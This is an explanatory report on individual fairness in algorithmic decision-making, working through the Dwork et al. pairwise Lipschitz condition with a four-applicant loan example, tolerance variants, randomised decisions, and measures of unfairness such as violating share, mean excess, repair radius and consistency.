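# Individual fairness as a constraint on pairs of people: similarity metrics, tolerances and the measurement of unfairness

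## What does "treat similar people similarly" mean when written as a constraint?

Individual fairness requires systems that make decisions about people, such as a bank's loan model or a university's admissions procedure, to give similar treatment to people who are similar for the task at hand. This is an old idea, which philosophers call the principle of treating like cases alike. The principle does not settle much by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Algorithmic Fairness* describes writers who all accept it but disagree about which similarities matter morally, and why.

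*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned "treat similar people similarly" into an inequality that must hold for every pair of people. Later authors usually cite the 2012 conference version. The inequality remains the standard definition, and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) still presents it as canonical.

### A limit on every pair

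The inequality compares the difference in how two people are treated with the difference between them. A predictor h gives each person x a score h(x) between 0 and 1. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, read this score as a probability, so a loan applicant with a score of 0.55 has a 55 per cent chance of approval. The difference in treatment between two people is the gap between their scores, |h(x) − h(x′)|. The distance d(x, x′) measures how different the two people are with respect to a particular task. A distance of 0 means that the decision-maker should treat them alike.

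Suppose four people apply for a loan. A regulator has placed them on an agreed scale of creditworthiness from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the absolute difference between their positions on it. The lender has trained a model on its own records, and the model's scores do not quite follow the regulator's scale.

| Applicant | Creditworthiness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.10 |
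| B | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The condition, in its strict form, is that for every pair

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

A pair that exceeds this limit is a violation, and the amount over the limit is the excess. Four applicants make six pairs.

| Pair | Distance | Score gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| AC | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| AD | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
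| BC | 0.2 | 0.10 | none |
| BD | 0.6 | 0.50 | none |
| CD | 0.4 | 0.40 | none |

Three pairs violate the constraint, and all three include A. A and B are only 0.1 apart in creditworthiness, yet B is four and a half times as likely to get the loan. C and D are exactly at their limit, which satisfies the constraint. The inequality does not determine whether the lender should raise A's score or lower the other three.

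The constraint also sets only a maximum difference between scores, not a minimum. The scores of B and C may differ by up to 0.2, and the model's scores for them differ by 0.10, so there is no violation even if C deserved a clearer advantage. Cynthia Dwork accepted this limitation in the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016). She said that treating similar people similarly is essential to her notion of fairness but not all of it, because people with differences sometimes have to be treated differently.

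### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible results. An advertising network, for instance, may choose among a dozen credit-card offers. Dwork and colleagues therefore let M(x) stand for the whole probability distribution over outcomes that person x faces, and require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y,

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first measure they consider is the total variation distance,

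D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

with the sum running over all outcomes a. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. In de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, one user faces three outcomes with probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and another faces the same outcomes with 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. The differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and half their sum is 0.01. The condition holds for these two users as long as their distance is at least 0.01.

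When the only outcomes are yes and no, the total variation distance simplifies to the score gap. If p and q are two people's chances of a yes, their chances of a no are 1 − p and 1 − q, and the distance is ½(|p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|) = |p − q|. The general condition therefore becomes the one in the table.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so whoever sets the distance between people has to scale it so that very similar people are close to 0 apart and very different people close to 1. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also study a measure built on ratios of probabilities. Under that measure, chances of 0.01 and 0.02 are far apart because one is double the other, while total variation puts them only 0.01 apart. With the ratio measure, the condition generalises differential privacy, a guarantee that the results of a database query barely depend on any one person's record.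 Rothblum and Yona use the plain difference between scores.

The fairness condition is called a Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a function whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Zhao and Ng write this multiple as a constant c in front of the distance, while the 2011 version includes it in the distance. The distance only has to be nonnegative, the same in both directions, and 0 between a person and themselves. A similarity metric also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to D is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to D. Differences in creditworthiness obey it (0.7 is no more than 0.1 + 0.6).

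The condition is of little use without probabilities. If the lender can answer only with a definite yes or no, every score is 0 or 1, and so is the gap between any two scores. No two of the four applicants are 1.0 apart, so all four would have to get the same answer. Probabilities let the chance of a loan rise gradually along the scale, but the condition then guarantees only that similar people have similar chances. Two identical applicants with a score of 0.5 can still get different answers.

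A lender that uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions loses even this guarantee. With a cut-off at 0.5, the lender refuses B and approves C, although they are only 0.2 apart and their scores comfortably met the condition. Dwork and colleagues prove that nothing done to an outcome after the random draw can break the condition. Their result doesn't cover a cut-off, because a cut-off acts on the probability and replaces the draw. Cut-offs are ordinary in lending, and de Raaij gives a credit score of 620 as a common one for prime-rate loans.

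### Why pairs and not averages

Dwork and colleagues had online advertising in mind. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2010 that a tracking network used website visitors' browsing history, location and shopping to sort them into 66 groups, and that Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

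One obvious remedy is to hide race and sex from the model. It does not go far, because other features carry much of the same information. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, includes a simulation of 5,000 people in which one variable behaves like a postcode in a segregated city. A model with access to everything, group membership included, gave the two groups average predictions 0.105 apart. A model with only the postcode-like variable gave averages 0.147 apart. (It had also lost the variable for people's actual ability to repay, so the comparison is somewhat loaded, but it does show that a gap can survive the deletion of the group label.)

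Group fairness instead compares the model's outputs across groups. Its simplest version, demographic or statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable outcomes in each group. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice is a looser benchmark, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Lenders use group comparisons too. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in and around US finance. They found that firms screen a model's input features for protected characteristics and close proxies, and test the riskiest models for disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on a protected group. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the Equal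 Credit Opportunity Act. That does not settle what the statute itself prohibits, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it covers disparate impact.

An average can look fair even when particular people fare badly. Dwork and colleagues give three examples, of which subset targeting is the clearest. An advertiser shows an offer to members of a protected group who are likely to want it, and to people outside the group who are very unlikely to want it. If there are 100 people in the group and 100 outside it, and half of each are interested in the product, the advertiser picks the 50 interested members and the 50 uninterested outsiders. The offer reaches 50 per cent of the people on each side, so parity holds exactly.

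But an interested person outside the protected group never sees the offer, while an equally interested member always does. If distance is the difference in interest, they are at distance 0 with a score gap of 1. There are 2,500 such pairs among the interested and 2,500 more among the uninterested. The advertiser also benefits, because nearly everyone who clicks will belong to the protected group. If the groups were swapped, the same scheme would keep a good offer from the very members of the protected group who could use it, and the parity figures would look just as good.

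De Raaij's notes contain a smaller case of the same kind. Two groups each have four people, two of whom are qualified. The classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Half of each group receives the favourable outcome, so parity holds again. With distance 0 between equally qualified people and 1 between the rest, eight of the 28 pairs violate the constraint.

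Dwork and colleagues also describe what they call reverse tokenism, in which a bank accused of refusing someone for belonging to a minority defends itself by pointing to an obviously better-qualified majority applicant whom it also refused. Sacrificing one applicant barely changes a group's average, but under a pairwise limit that refusal stands out against every similar applicant the bank accepted. Whether the pairwise condition also delivers group parity depends on how far apart the groups are under the chosen distance.

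### Who was meant to supply the distance

Everything so far depends on the distance, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend to let the lender choose it. Their framework does not require trust in the "vendor", their term for whoever wants to classify people. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the distance, or that a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would be public and open to continual argument. Ideally it would express the truth about who is similar to whom or, failing that, society's best current approximation.

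Within those limits, the vendor may pursue its own business goals. It assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and different losses lead to different predictors under the same distance. For example, one advertiser may want to reach people with poor credit, and another people with good credit.

Each distance is specific to one task. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Dwork pointed out that discriminating between people makes sense in advertising hair products but is illegal in advertising financial ones. The distance may also have to take group membership into account, hence the "awareness" in the paper's title. Suppose a minority steers its able students towards mathematics, while the majority steers its own towards finance. A recruiter who looks only for finance students will miss the minority's able students. A sensible distance would place a minority mathematics student close to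 a majority finance student.

In a review of the field, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) instead define similarity on non-sensitive features alone, which would rule the comparison out. The inequality is the same under both definitions, but it protects different people. They also say that individual fairness has been less common in applied work than group measures because it is difficult to specify a distance, whereas group measures need only the model's outputs, the observed outcomes and a record of who belongs to which group. Dwork herself doubted in 2016 that people could agree on who is similar to whom.

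### The constant predictor

The lender can satisfy the condition without knowing the distance by giving every applicant the same score, such as 0.5. Every score gap is then 0, and distances are never negative, so no pair can violate the condition. Rothblum and Yona remark that such a constant predictor is perfectly fair by this definition. But it is useless to the lender, because it gives A and D the same chance of a loan.

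Fairness in this sense is therefore always possible, and the difficulty is combining it with accuracy. Dwork and colleagues use a linear program to find the predictor with the smallest expected loss among all those that respect every pair's limit. The accuracy the lender has to give up depends heavily on the distance. If the lender had copied the regulator's scale as its scores, all six score gaps would have equalled the distances and there would be nothing to repair. If the regulator had instead declared all four applicants alike, only constant predictors would satisfy the limits. Rothblum and Yona do not assume that the distance is helpful, and they accept that under some distances a fair predictor cannot match the accuracy of the most accurate one.

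Many later papers add a small tolerance α to the limit, so each pair must satisfy |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + α.

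## What does a tolerance permit, and in what forms is it written?

A tolerance α raises the limit for every pair by the same amount, so each excess in the loan example shrinks by α while the scores stay the same.

| Tolerance α | Excess AB | Excess AC | Excess AD | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | none | none | 1 |
| 0.25 | none | none | none | 0 |

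At 0.25 the lender's existing model passes, although B is still four and a half times as likely as A to get the loan.

The tolerance is in the same units as the scores, so 0.1 means ten percentage points in the chance of a loan. The lender could start from scores that meet the strict condition and take 0.1 off the score of every applicant from one neighbourhood, provided no score falls below 0. The deduction changes any gap by at most 0.1, so no pair would violate the constraint. Yet two equally creditworthy people could have chances of 0.6 and 0.5 purely because of where they live. A tolerance therefore permits deliberate differences as well as random error, which is a good reason to keep it small.

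### Four forms

The additive form limits the gap to the distance plus α. Rothblum and Yona use it, as do two papers on systems that learn from an auditor's complaints, *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) and *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022). The multiplicative form limits the gap to L times the distance, where L is a fixed number, and setting L = 1 gives the strict condition.

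Other authors limit the score gap only for people who are close to each other. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, scales the distance so that similar people are at most 1 apart and sets a fixed tolerance for their score gap. Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in a survey of algorithmic fairness, apply the limit to pairs whose distance is approximately 0, without specifying how near to 0 it must be. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explicitly state one limit for the distance between inputs and another for the distance between outcomes.

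In the table, "gap" is the score gap, d is the distance and s is a cutoff on the distance.

| Form | Condition | Reading | Two people at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | gap ≤ d + α | Treatment may differ by the distance plus a fixed margin | may differ by α |
| Multiplicative | gap ≤ L·d | Treatment may differ in proportion to the distance | may not differ |
| Threshold | if d ≤ 1, then gap ≤ α | Similar people may differ by a fixed margin, others by any amount | may differ by α |
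| Two-number | if d ≤ s, then gap ≤ α | The same, with the cutoff stated separately | may differ by α |

The last two are the same rule on different scales, because dividing every distance by s turns a cutoff of s into a cutoff of 1. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) combine the additive and multiplicative forms in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, allowing a gap of up to a multiple of the distance plus a constant.

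A multiplicative limit implies a two-number limit, with a tolerance of L·s at any cutoff s, but the reverse fails for any single choice of the two numbers. For example, two identical applicants with scores of 0.50 and 0.55 satisfy a two-number rule with both numbers at 0.1 but violate every multiplicative rule. The two forms agree only if the two-number rule holds at every cutoff at once, with the tolerance shrinking in proportion to the cutoff. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give both forms and call them equivalent, which is too strong.

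Wu and colleagues note that neither their combined form nor the two-number form fully covers the other. Take an additive tolerance of 0.1 and a two-number rule with a cutoff of 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.2. A pair 0.3 apart with a gap of 0.35 passes the additive rule but fails the two-number rule. A pair 0.4 apart with a gap of 0.9 fails the additive rule but passes the two-number rule.

The two-number form is common in work on checking finished models. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) and *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) check a model by searching for the largest score gap between any two possible people whose distance is within the cutoff. The model passes if that gap is within the tolerance, so a pass also covers people who have never applied. Benussi and colleagues describe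 the form as a slight variation on the original Lipschitz condition.

The same Greek letters mean different things from paper to paper. The slack that this report writes as α appears as follows.

| Work | Form | Their letter for the slack | Their other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | additive | γ | α is the share of pairs in violation |
| Bechavod and colleagues | additive | α | β is the share of pairs in violation |
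| Gillen and colleagues | additive | ε | |
| Wu and colleagues | combined | β | α multiplies the distance |
| Wu and colleagues | two-number | τ | σ is the cutoff |
| Friedler and colleagues | two-number | ε′ | ε is the cutoff |
| John and colleagues, Benussi and colleagues | two-number | δ | ε is the cutoff |
| Shah | threshold | ε | in the multiplicative form, ε multiplies the distance |
| Pessach and Shmueli | threshold | ε | |

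### Chains of similar people

Suppose the additive limit applies to every pair, and the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Then for any three people x, y and z,

d(x, z) + α ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) + α ≤ (d(x, y) + α) + (d(y, z) + α).

The direct limit between x and z is never looser than the combined limit through y. The tolerance therefore counts only once for any two people, however many others lie between them. With α = 0.1, the direct limit for A and D is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The route through B and C would allow 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 plus three tolerances, or 1.0, but the stricter direct limit applies.

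This depends on the triangle inequality, which Bechavod and colleagues do not assume, because people's judgments of similarity may not obey it. For example, an auditor might put x and y 0.1 apart, y and z 0.1 apart, but x and z 0.9 apart. Under the strict condition, the treatment of x and z can differ by at most 0.2, because each can differ from y by at most 0.1. A tolerance of 0.1 raises each of those limits to 0.2, so x and z can differ by up to 0.4, an increase of twice the tolerance.

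When the rule covers only close pairs, the permitted gaps add up. If each person in a chain is similar to the next and the rule permits a gap of α between them, then it permits a gap of kα between the ends of a chain of k steps. In Shah's example, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Only neighbours count as similar, and the tolerance is 0.05, so the ends may differ by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

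The two people at the ends of the chain may differ by up to 0.2, which is more than neighbours may, but this still restricts two people whom nobody has declared similar. Their scores are 1.0 apart, so at least one of them must move by at least 0.4. Scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 satisfy the rule without moving anyone further than that. At this tolerance of 0.05 per step, a chain of twenty or more steps would not limit the gap between the people at its ends, because no gap can exceed 1. The rule also does not limit the gap between people whom no chain connects. Shah points out that limits within each of two communities allow everyone in one to score 0 and everyone in the other to score 1.

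### The edge of the cutoff

A threshold rule is discontinuous. Suppose the cutoff is 1, the tolerance is 0.1, and two people have scores of 0 and 1. If the distance between them is 0.99, each score must move by 0.45 to bring the two within 0.1 of each other. If the distance is 1.01, the scores can stay as they are. Under the additive form, the same change in distance would move the allowed gap between scores by only 0.02.

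The loan applicants show how a chain can soften this. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.2. A and C are exactly 0.3 apart, so their treatment may differ by at most 0.2. If the regulator revises C's creditworthiness from 0.50 to 0.51, they are 0.31 apart and the limit no longer applies to them directly. But B is still within 0.3 of each of them, so B's treatment may differ from each of theirs by at most 0.2, which limits the difference between A and C to 0.4. Without B, there would be no limit on that difference.

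Despite this, a threshold has a practical advantage because it requires only two judgments, whether two people are similar and whether a given gap between them is acceptable. Shah asked survey respondents both kinds of question. The multiplicative form also assumes that the acceptable gap grows linearly with distance, an assumption people may not share.

### Yes-or-no decisions

A deterministic yes-or-no rule gives any two people decisions that differ by either 0 or 1, so under the additive form it can treat them differently only if d + α ≥ 1. The widest break between neighbours on the creditworthiness scale is the 0.4 between C and D, so the smallest tolerance that permits any distinction is 0.6. At that tolerance, the lender may approve D and refuse the others. But 0.6 is so large that, with randomised decisions, it would let two identical people have chances of approval of 0.2 and 0.8.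 As more applicants fill in the scale, the widest break narrows and the necessary tolerance approaches 1, which would allow any set of decisions.

Friedler and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the outcomes are discrete and the rule uses all of them, the rule cannot satisfy the two-number form with any tolerance below 1, because two people on either side of the boundary between yes and no can be very close together. This assumes a population without large gaps, so the result can fail in a small pool. With a cutoff of 0.3, for example, the lender could approve only D without violating the constraint.

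For yes-or-no classifiers, John and colleagues set the tolerance to 0, so close people must get the same answer. If a chain of close pairs connects everyone, the whole population must get the same answer. The condition is milder in a special case they describe, where two people count as close only if they match on everything except protected attributes, such as race.

Randomised decisions avoid the jump from 0 to 1, but they have drawbacks. Wu and colleagues note that the same person may get different answers on different occasions, and that someone who can try hundreds of times will probably get past even a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time. They look for ways to draw a single deterministic rule and keep using it.

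The simplest way to turn scores into decisions is to draw one number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose score is at least t. A and B then get different answers only if t falls between their scores, 0.10 and 0.45, which happens with probability 0.35, the gap between those scores. Averaged over the draw, every pair stays within the limit that its scores satisfied, and two people with the same score always get the same answer. Once the lender has drawn t, however, some similar people will get different answers.

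A single shared draw also makes the number of approvals vary more. If 1,000 applicants all have a score of 0.5, separate draws approve about 500 of them, while a shared draw approves all or none. An earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan makes the total steadier by giving people effectively unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues show that similar people with scores near 0.5 then get different answers about half the time. Their compromise usually gives similar people the same threshold and dissimilar people unrelated ones. In one example, the rule drawn has at least a three-in-four chance of treating both people identically in at least 76 per cent of the pairs within 0.05 of each other. The method works only for distances that have a suitable hashing scheme, a way of sorting people into buckets so that the chance of separating two people equals the distance between them.

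Over a continuous range of people, a lender that draws from a list of N yes-or-no rules cannot reduce the additive slack below 1/N if at least one rule approves some people and rejects others.

A lender can also meet the limit on scores without changing any decision. Shah demonstrates this by pulling all scores towards 0.5. Halving each loan applicant's distance from 0.5 gives A 0.30, B 0.475, C 0.525 and D 0.725. At α = 0.1, this reduces the number of violations from three to zero. But if the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it still refuses A and B and approves C and D. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, shrinking each score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size removed every violation that Shah had observed. It did not change the accuracy of the yes-or-no decisions, but it made the probabilities less accurate.

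### Reasons to want a tolerance

One reason for a tolerance is measurement error. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision, such as an applicant's grit, from the evidence available, such as a survey-based grit score. Suppose that observed distances are always within 0.02 of the true ones, and that score gaps never exceed the observed distances by more than 0.03. Then no score gap exceeds the true distance by more than 0.05. Even a lender that meets the strict condition on its own data can guarantee only a tolerance of 0.02 relative to the true distances.

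This reasoning assumes that the error is small for everyone. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students. A small uniform tolerance does not correct for that kind of error.

In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, α is the tolerance of the auditor, who objects only when the gap between two people's predictions exceeds the distance between them by more than α. Their guarantee also needs a tolerance gap ε. The auditor reacts to excesses above α + ε, while the learner competes with predictors that satisfy α. Each reported pair exceeds the stricter limit by at least ε, and the learner's penalty for it must be large enough for that excess to matter. A smaller ε requires a larger penalty, and at ε = 0 no finite penalty would be enough.

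Gillen and colleagues need a tolerance, ε, because an adversary may choose which people arrive. A learner that does not know the distance cannot avoid arbitrarily small violations in this setting, so Gillen and colleagues bound only the number of violations larger than ε. The bound grows without limit as ε approaches 0, but only logarithmically in 1/ε.

Rothblum and Yona need the tolerance to extend fairness from a sample to a population. A pair counts as a violation when its gap exceeds the limit, so a tiny change in a score can change that pair's count from 0 to 1. Their proof replaces this jump with a line of slope G, which adds 1/G to the tolerance. A slope of 20, for example, adds 0.05. A steeper line adds less but requires a larger sample.

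## How is unfairness measured across many pairs?

A lender with 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs to check. A list of every excess would be little use to a regulator, so researchers use one of several measures to condense the list into a single number. The table gives five such numbers for the four loan applicants, first under the strict condition and then with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Measure | Definition | α = 0 | α = 0.1 |
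|---|---|---|---|
| Worst excess | largest excess of any pair | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Violating share, β | proportion of pairs in violation | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Mean excess | total excess divided by the number of pairs | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Nearest-neighbour consistency | 1 minus the average gap between a person's score and the nearest neighbour's | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Repair radius | smallest r such that violations can disappear without any score moving by more than r | 0.125 | 0.075 |

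The tolerance more than halves the mean excess but doesn't change the share of pairs that violate the constraint. It has no effect on nearest-neighbour consistency, because that formula doesn't include a limit on the gap.

### The worst pair

The worst excess, 0.25 for A and B, is also the smallest tolerance at which every pair would pass. Every applicant therefore has a guarantee that their chance of a loan differs from anyone else's by at most the distance between them plus 0.25.

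The worst excess does not measure how common such treatment is. It is the same whether one pair among 499,500 is bad or ten thousand are equally bad. Sampling can also easily underestimate it. If one pair in a million is a violation, an auditor who checks 10,000 random pairs has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. John and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over all possible people, as do Benussi and colleagues.

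Some papers instead use the ratio of score gap to distance. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymising data affects fairness, includes a measure of a model's maximum sensitivity to changes in its input. For the loan applicants, the largest ratio is 0.35/0.1 = 3.5, again from A and B. A ratio gives great weight to very close pairs. Two people 0.001 apart with scores 0.01 apart have a ratio of 10, although their excess is only 0.009. If two people are at distance 0, any difference in their scores makes the ratio infinite.

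### Counting violations and adding them up

The violating share is the probability that two people drawn at random form a violation:

β = Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + α ].

Rothblum and Yona base their definition of approximate fairness on it. A predictor passes if β is no larger than a level chosen in advance.

This count doesn't depend on the size of the violations, so the share can fall while the largest violation grows. Suppose the lender changes the four scores from 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 to 0.10, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80. Only the pair A and B now violates the strict condition, so the share falls from 3/6 to 1/6, but that pair's excess grows from 0.25 to 0.40.

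The mean excess accounts for the size of each violation by averaging max(0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)) over all pairs, so pairs within their limits count as 0. For the original scores it is (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15)/6 ≈ 0.092. Rothblum and Yona find this number harder to interpret as a protection for people, but much easier to work with. For linear predictors, a cap on the mean excess is a convex constraint, which standard optimisation methods can handle, while a cap on the number of violations is not convex.

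A cap on the mean excess also implies a cap on the violating share. Suppose the mean excess is at most τ, and let β be the share of pairs that exceed their distance by more than α. Those pairs alone contribute at least αβ to the mean, and no pair contributes less than 0. So αβ ≤ τ, and therefore

β ≤ τ/α.

For the loan applicants at α = 0.2, the bound is 0.092/0.2 ≈ 0.46, and the true share is 1/6. At α = 0.1, the bound is 0.92 and the true share is 1/2. At α = 0 there is no bound, because a tiny mean excess could come from a tiny excess in every pair.

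A reverse bound also holds, but it is loose. If at most a share β of pairs exceed their distance by more than α, the mean excess is at most β + (1 − β)α, since no excess can be larger than 1. With β = 1 per cent and α = 0.1, a predictor that meets this standard may have a mean excess as high as 0.109, but a lender that wants to guarantee the standard by capping the mean excess has to set the cap at 0.001. That cap rules out many predictors that meet the standard. Rothblum and Yona describe this gap as the drawback of the easier optimisation.

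Even when the average excess is only 0.001, some pairs may be treated very unfairly. The excess could be zero in most pairs but 0.1 in one pair in a hundred, or 1 in one pair in a thousand. An excess of 1 means that one person is certain to get a loan and an identical person is certain to be refused.

(Gillen and colleagues, whose learner decides on people as they arrive, count violations over the whole sequence of decisions instead.)

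### What a small violating share can hide

A predictor can meet a 2 per cent limit on the share of violating pairs even if every pair that includes a member of a small minority is a violation. Suppose the minority makes up 1 per cent of applicants. Two random applicants both come from outside the minority with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so only 1.99 per cent of pairs include at least one minority member, which is below the limit.

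A group that makes up a share p of the population appears in 2p − p² of all pairs. A cap of β therefore leaves groups with a share of up to about β/2 unprotected. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover single people or small groups, and that this is a problem in some settings.

Larger groups do get some protection, but only on average. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population and β is 2 per cent, then the predictor violates the constraint for a random member paired with a random applicant at most 10 per cent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. These violations may be spread unevenly across the group. One twentieth of the group is 1 per cent of the population, and pairs that include at least one of those people make up just under 2 per cent of all pairs, so the predictor could violate the constraint in every one of those pairs and in no others.

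Rothblum and Yona also restate the guarantee in terms of each person's personal share, which is the share of other people with whom that person forms a violation. A is in violation with all three other applicants, and B, C and D with one each, so their personal shares are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. These average 1/2, which is the violating share. Since personal shares always average β, at most β/s of the population can have a personal share above s. With β at 2 per cent, at most 20 per cent of people are in violation with more than a tenth of the population, and at most 4 per cent with more than half of it. This limits how many people the lender can treat very badly, but it doesn't protect any particular applicant. That would require a cap on the largest personal share or on the worst excess.

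Another difficulty with random pairs is that most of them consist of people who have little in common. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into 100 equally large categories, with distance 0 within a category and 1 between categories, and the lender gives each applicant a score of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Two people from different categories can't violate the constraint, whatever their scores. Two people from the same category violate it whenever their scores differ, which happens half the time, but only 1 per cent of random pairs come from the same category. The violating share is therefore only 0.5 per cent, even though the treatment is completely arbitrary. This makes a violating share hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the pairs were close.

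### The smallest repair

Shah measures unfairness by how far the scores would have to move to remove it. Take a fixed pool of people with scores h, and consider every set of scores that satisfies all the limits. The repair radius r is the smallest number such that one of these sets differs from h by no more than r for anyone. Shah gives an exact formula:

r = ½ · max over all pairs u, v of max(0, |h(u) − h(v)| − ρ(u, v)).

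Here ρ(u, v) is the tightest limit the rules imply on the gap between u and v, directly or through other people. If each protected pair is joined by a link whose length is the pair's permitted gap, then ρ(u, v) is the length of the shortest route from u to v, capped at 1.

The excess is halved because two people can share the adjustment. If A and B are 0.25 over their limit, their scores must move towards each other by 0.25 in total, so at least one must move by 0.125 or more. Under the additive form with a true metric, a pair's own limit is never looser than the combined limits along a chain through other people, so the repair radius is half the largest excess. That gives 0.125 under the strict condition and 0.075 at α = 0.1.

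Under a threshold rule, the radius can be much larger than half the worst excess. In Shah's chain of five people, every protected pair has an excess of 0.20, so half the worst excess is 0.10. But the radius is 0.40, because the two ends of the chain have to move much closer together. An auditor who looked only at the protected pairs would underestimate the necessary change by a factor of four.

Shah also gives a recipe for scores that achieve the radius. For each person u, compute

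L(u) = the smallest value of h(v) + ρ(u, v), and
U(u) = the largest value of h(v) − ρ(u, v),

where v runs over everyone in the pool, including u. The new score is the midpoint, (L(u) + U(u))/2. For the loan applicants under the strict condition, this gives the following.

| Applicant | Old score | L | U | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | +0.125 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 | −0.125 |
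| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | −0.075 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | −0.075 |

B's value of L comes from A, because if A's score stayed at 0.10, B's could be at most 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.20. B's value of U is B's own score, because no one else's score would require B's to be higher. All six pairs now satisfy the strict condition.

The midpoint repair minimises the largest change to any one score, but not the total change, which is 0.40. Raising A's score to 0.35 and leaving the others unchanged would also remove all three violations, with a total change of 0.25, but A's score would move by twice the repair radius. Another repair within the radius sets C at 0.525 and D at 0.925, with A and B as in the table. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, C loses the loan under the midpoint repair but not under this one. Shah notes that repairs with the same radius can change different scores,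 and suggests choosing between them by a further criterion, such as accuracy.

Like the worst excess, the repair radius depends on the most extreme case and does not measure how many people are affected. Its advantage is that any retrained model that satisfies the same limits for the same people must change at least one score by at least r.

Radii for different standards do not add up. In another of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard limits the first two people, and also the last two, to a gap of 1/6. Meeting it takes a movement of 1/12. A second standard limits only the middle two to a gap of 1/6, which also takes 1/12. Meeting both takes 1/4, three times as much as meeting either alone, because together they limit the gap between the first and last people to 1/2.

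The chain also makes the radius more sensitive to the tolerance. Each additional 0.01 of tolerance reduces the radius by 0.005 for the loan applicants and by 0.02 for the chain of five people, because the route between the ends of the chain includes the tolerance four times.

### Comparing people with their nearest neighbours

Measures that compare every pair of people require a lot of computation on large datasets. Zhao and Ng's version of Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, contains 46,447 people and therefore about 1.08 billion pairs. Comparing each person with ten nearest neighbours requires only 464,470 comparisons. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* uses nearest neighbours for this reason, even to approximate measures defined over every pair.

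The best-known measure of this kind is consistency, which goes back to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues on learning fair representations of data. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) writes it as

1 − (1/n) Σ |h(xᵢ) − average score of the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ|,

where the sum runs over all n people. A value of 1 is the best possible. With one neighbour each, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, C's is B and D's is C. The gaps are 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.40, which average 0.30, so the consistency is 0.70.

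The largest contribution comes from D, even though C and D are exactly at their limit and do not violate the constraint. This happens because the formula uses the distance only to choose the neighbours. A lender that copied the regulator's scale as its scores would satisfy the strict condition for every pair but get only 0.80, while one that gave everyone 0.5 would get a perfect 1. With one neighbour each, the measure also never compares A with C or D, so it misses two of the three violations.

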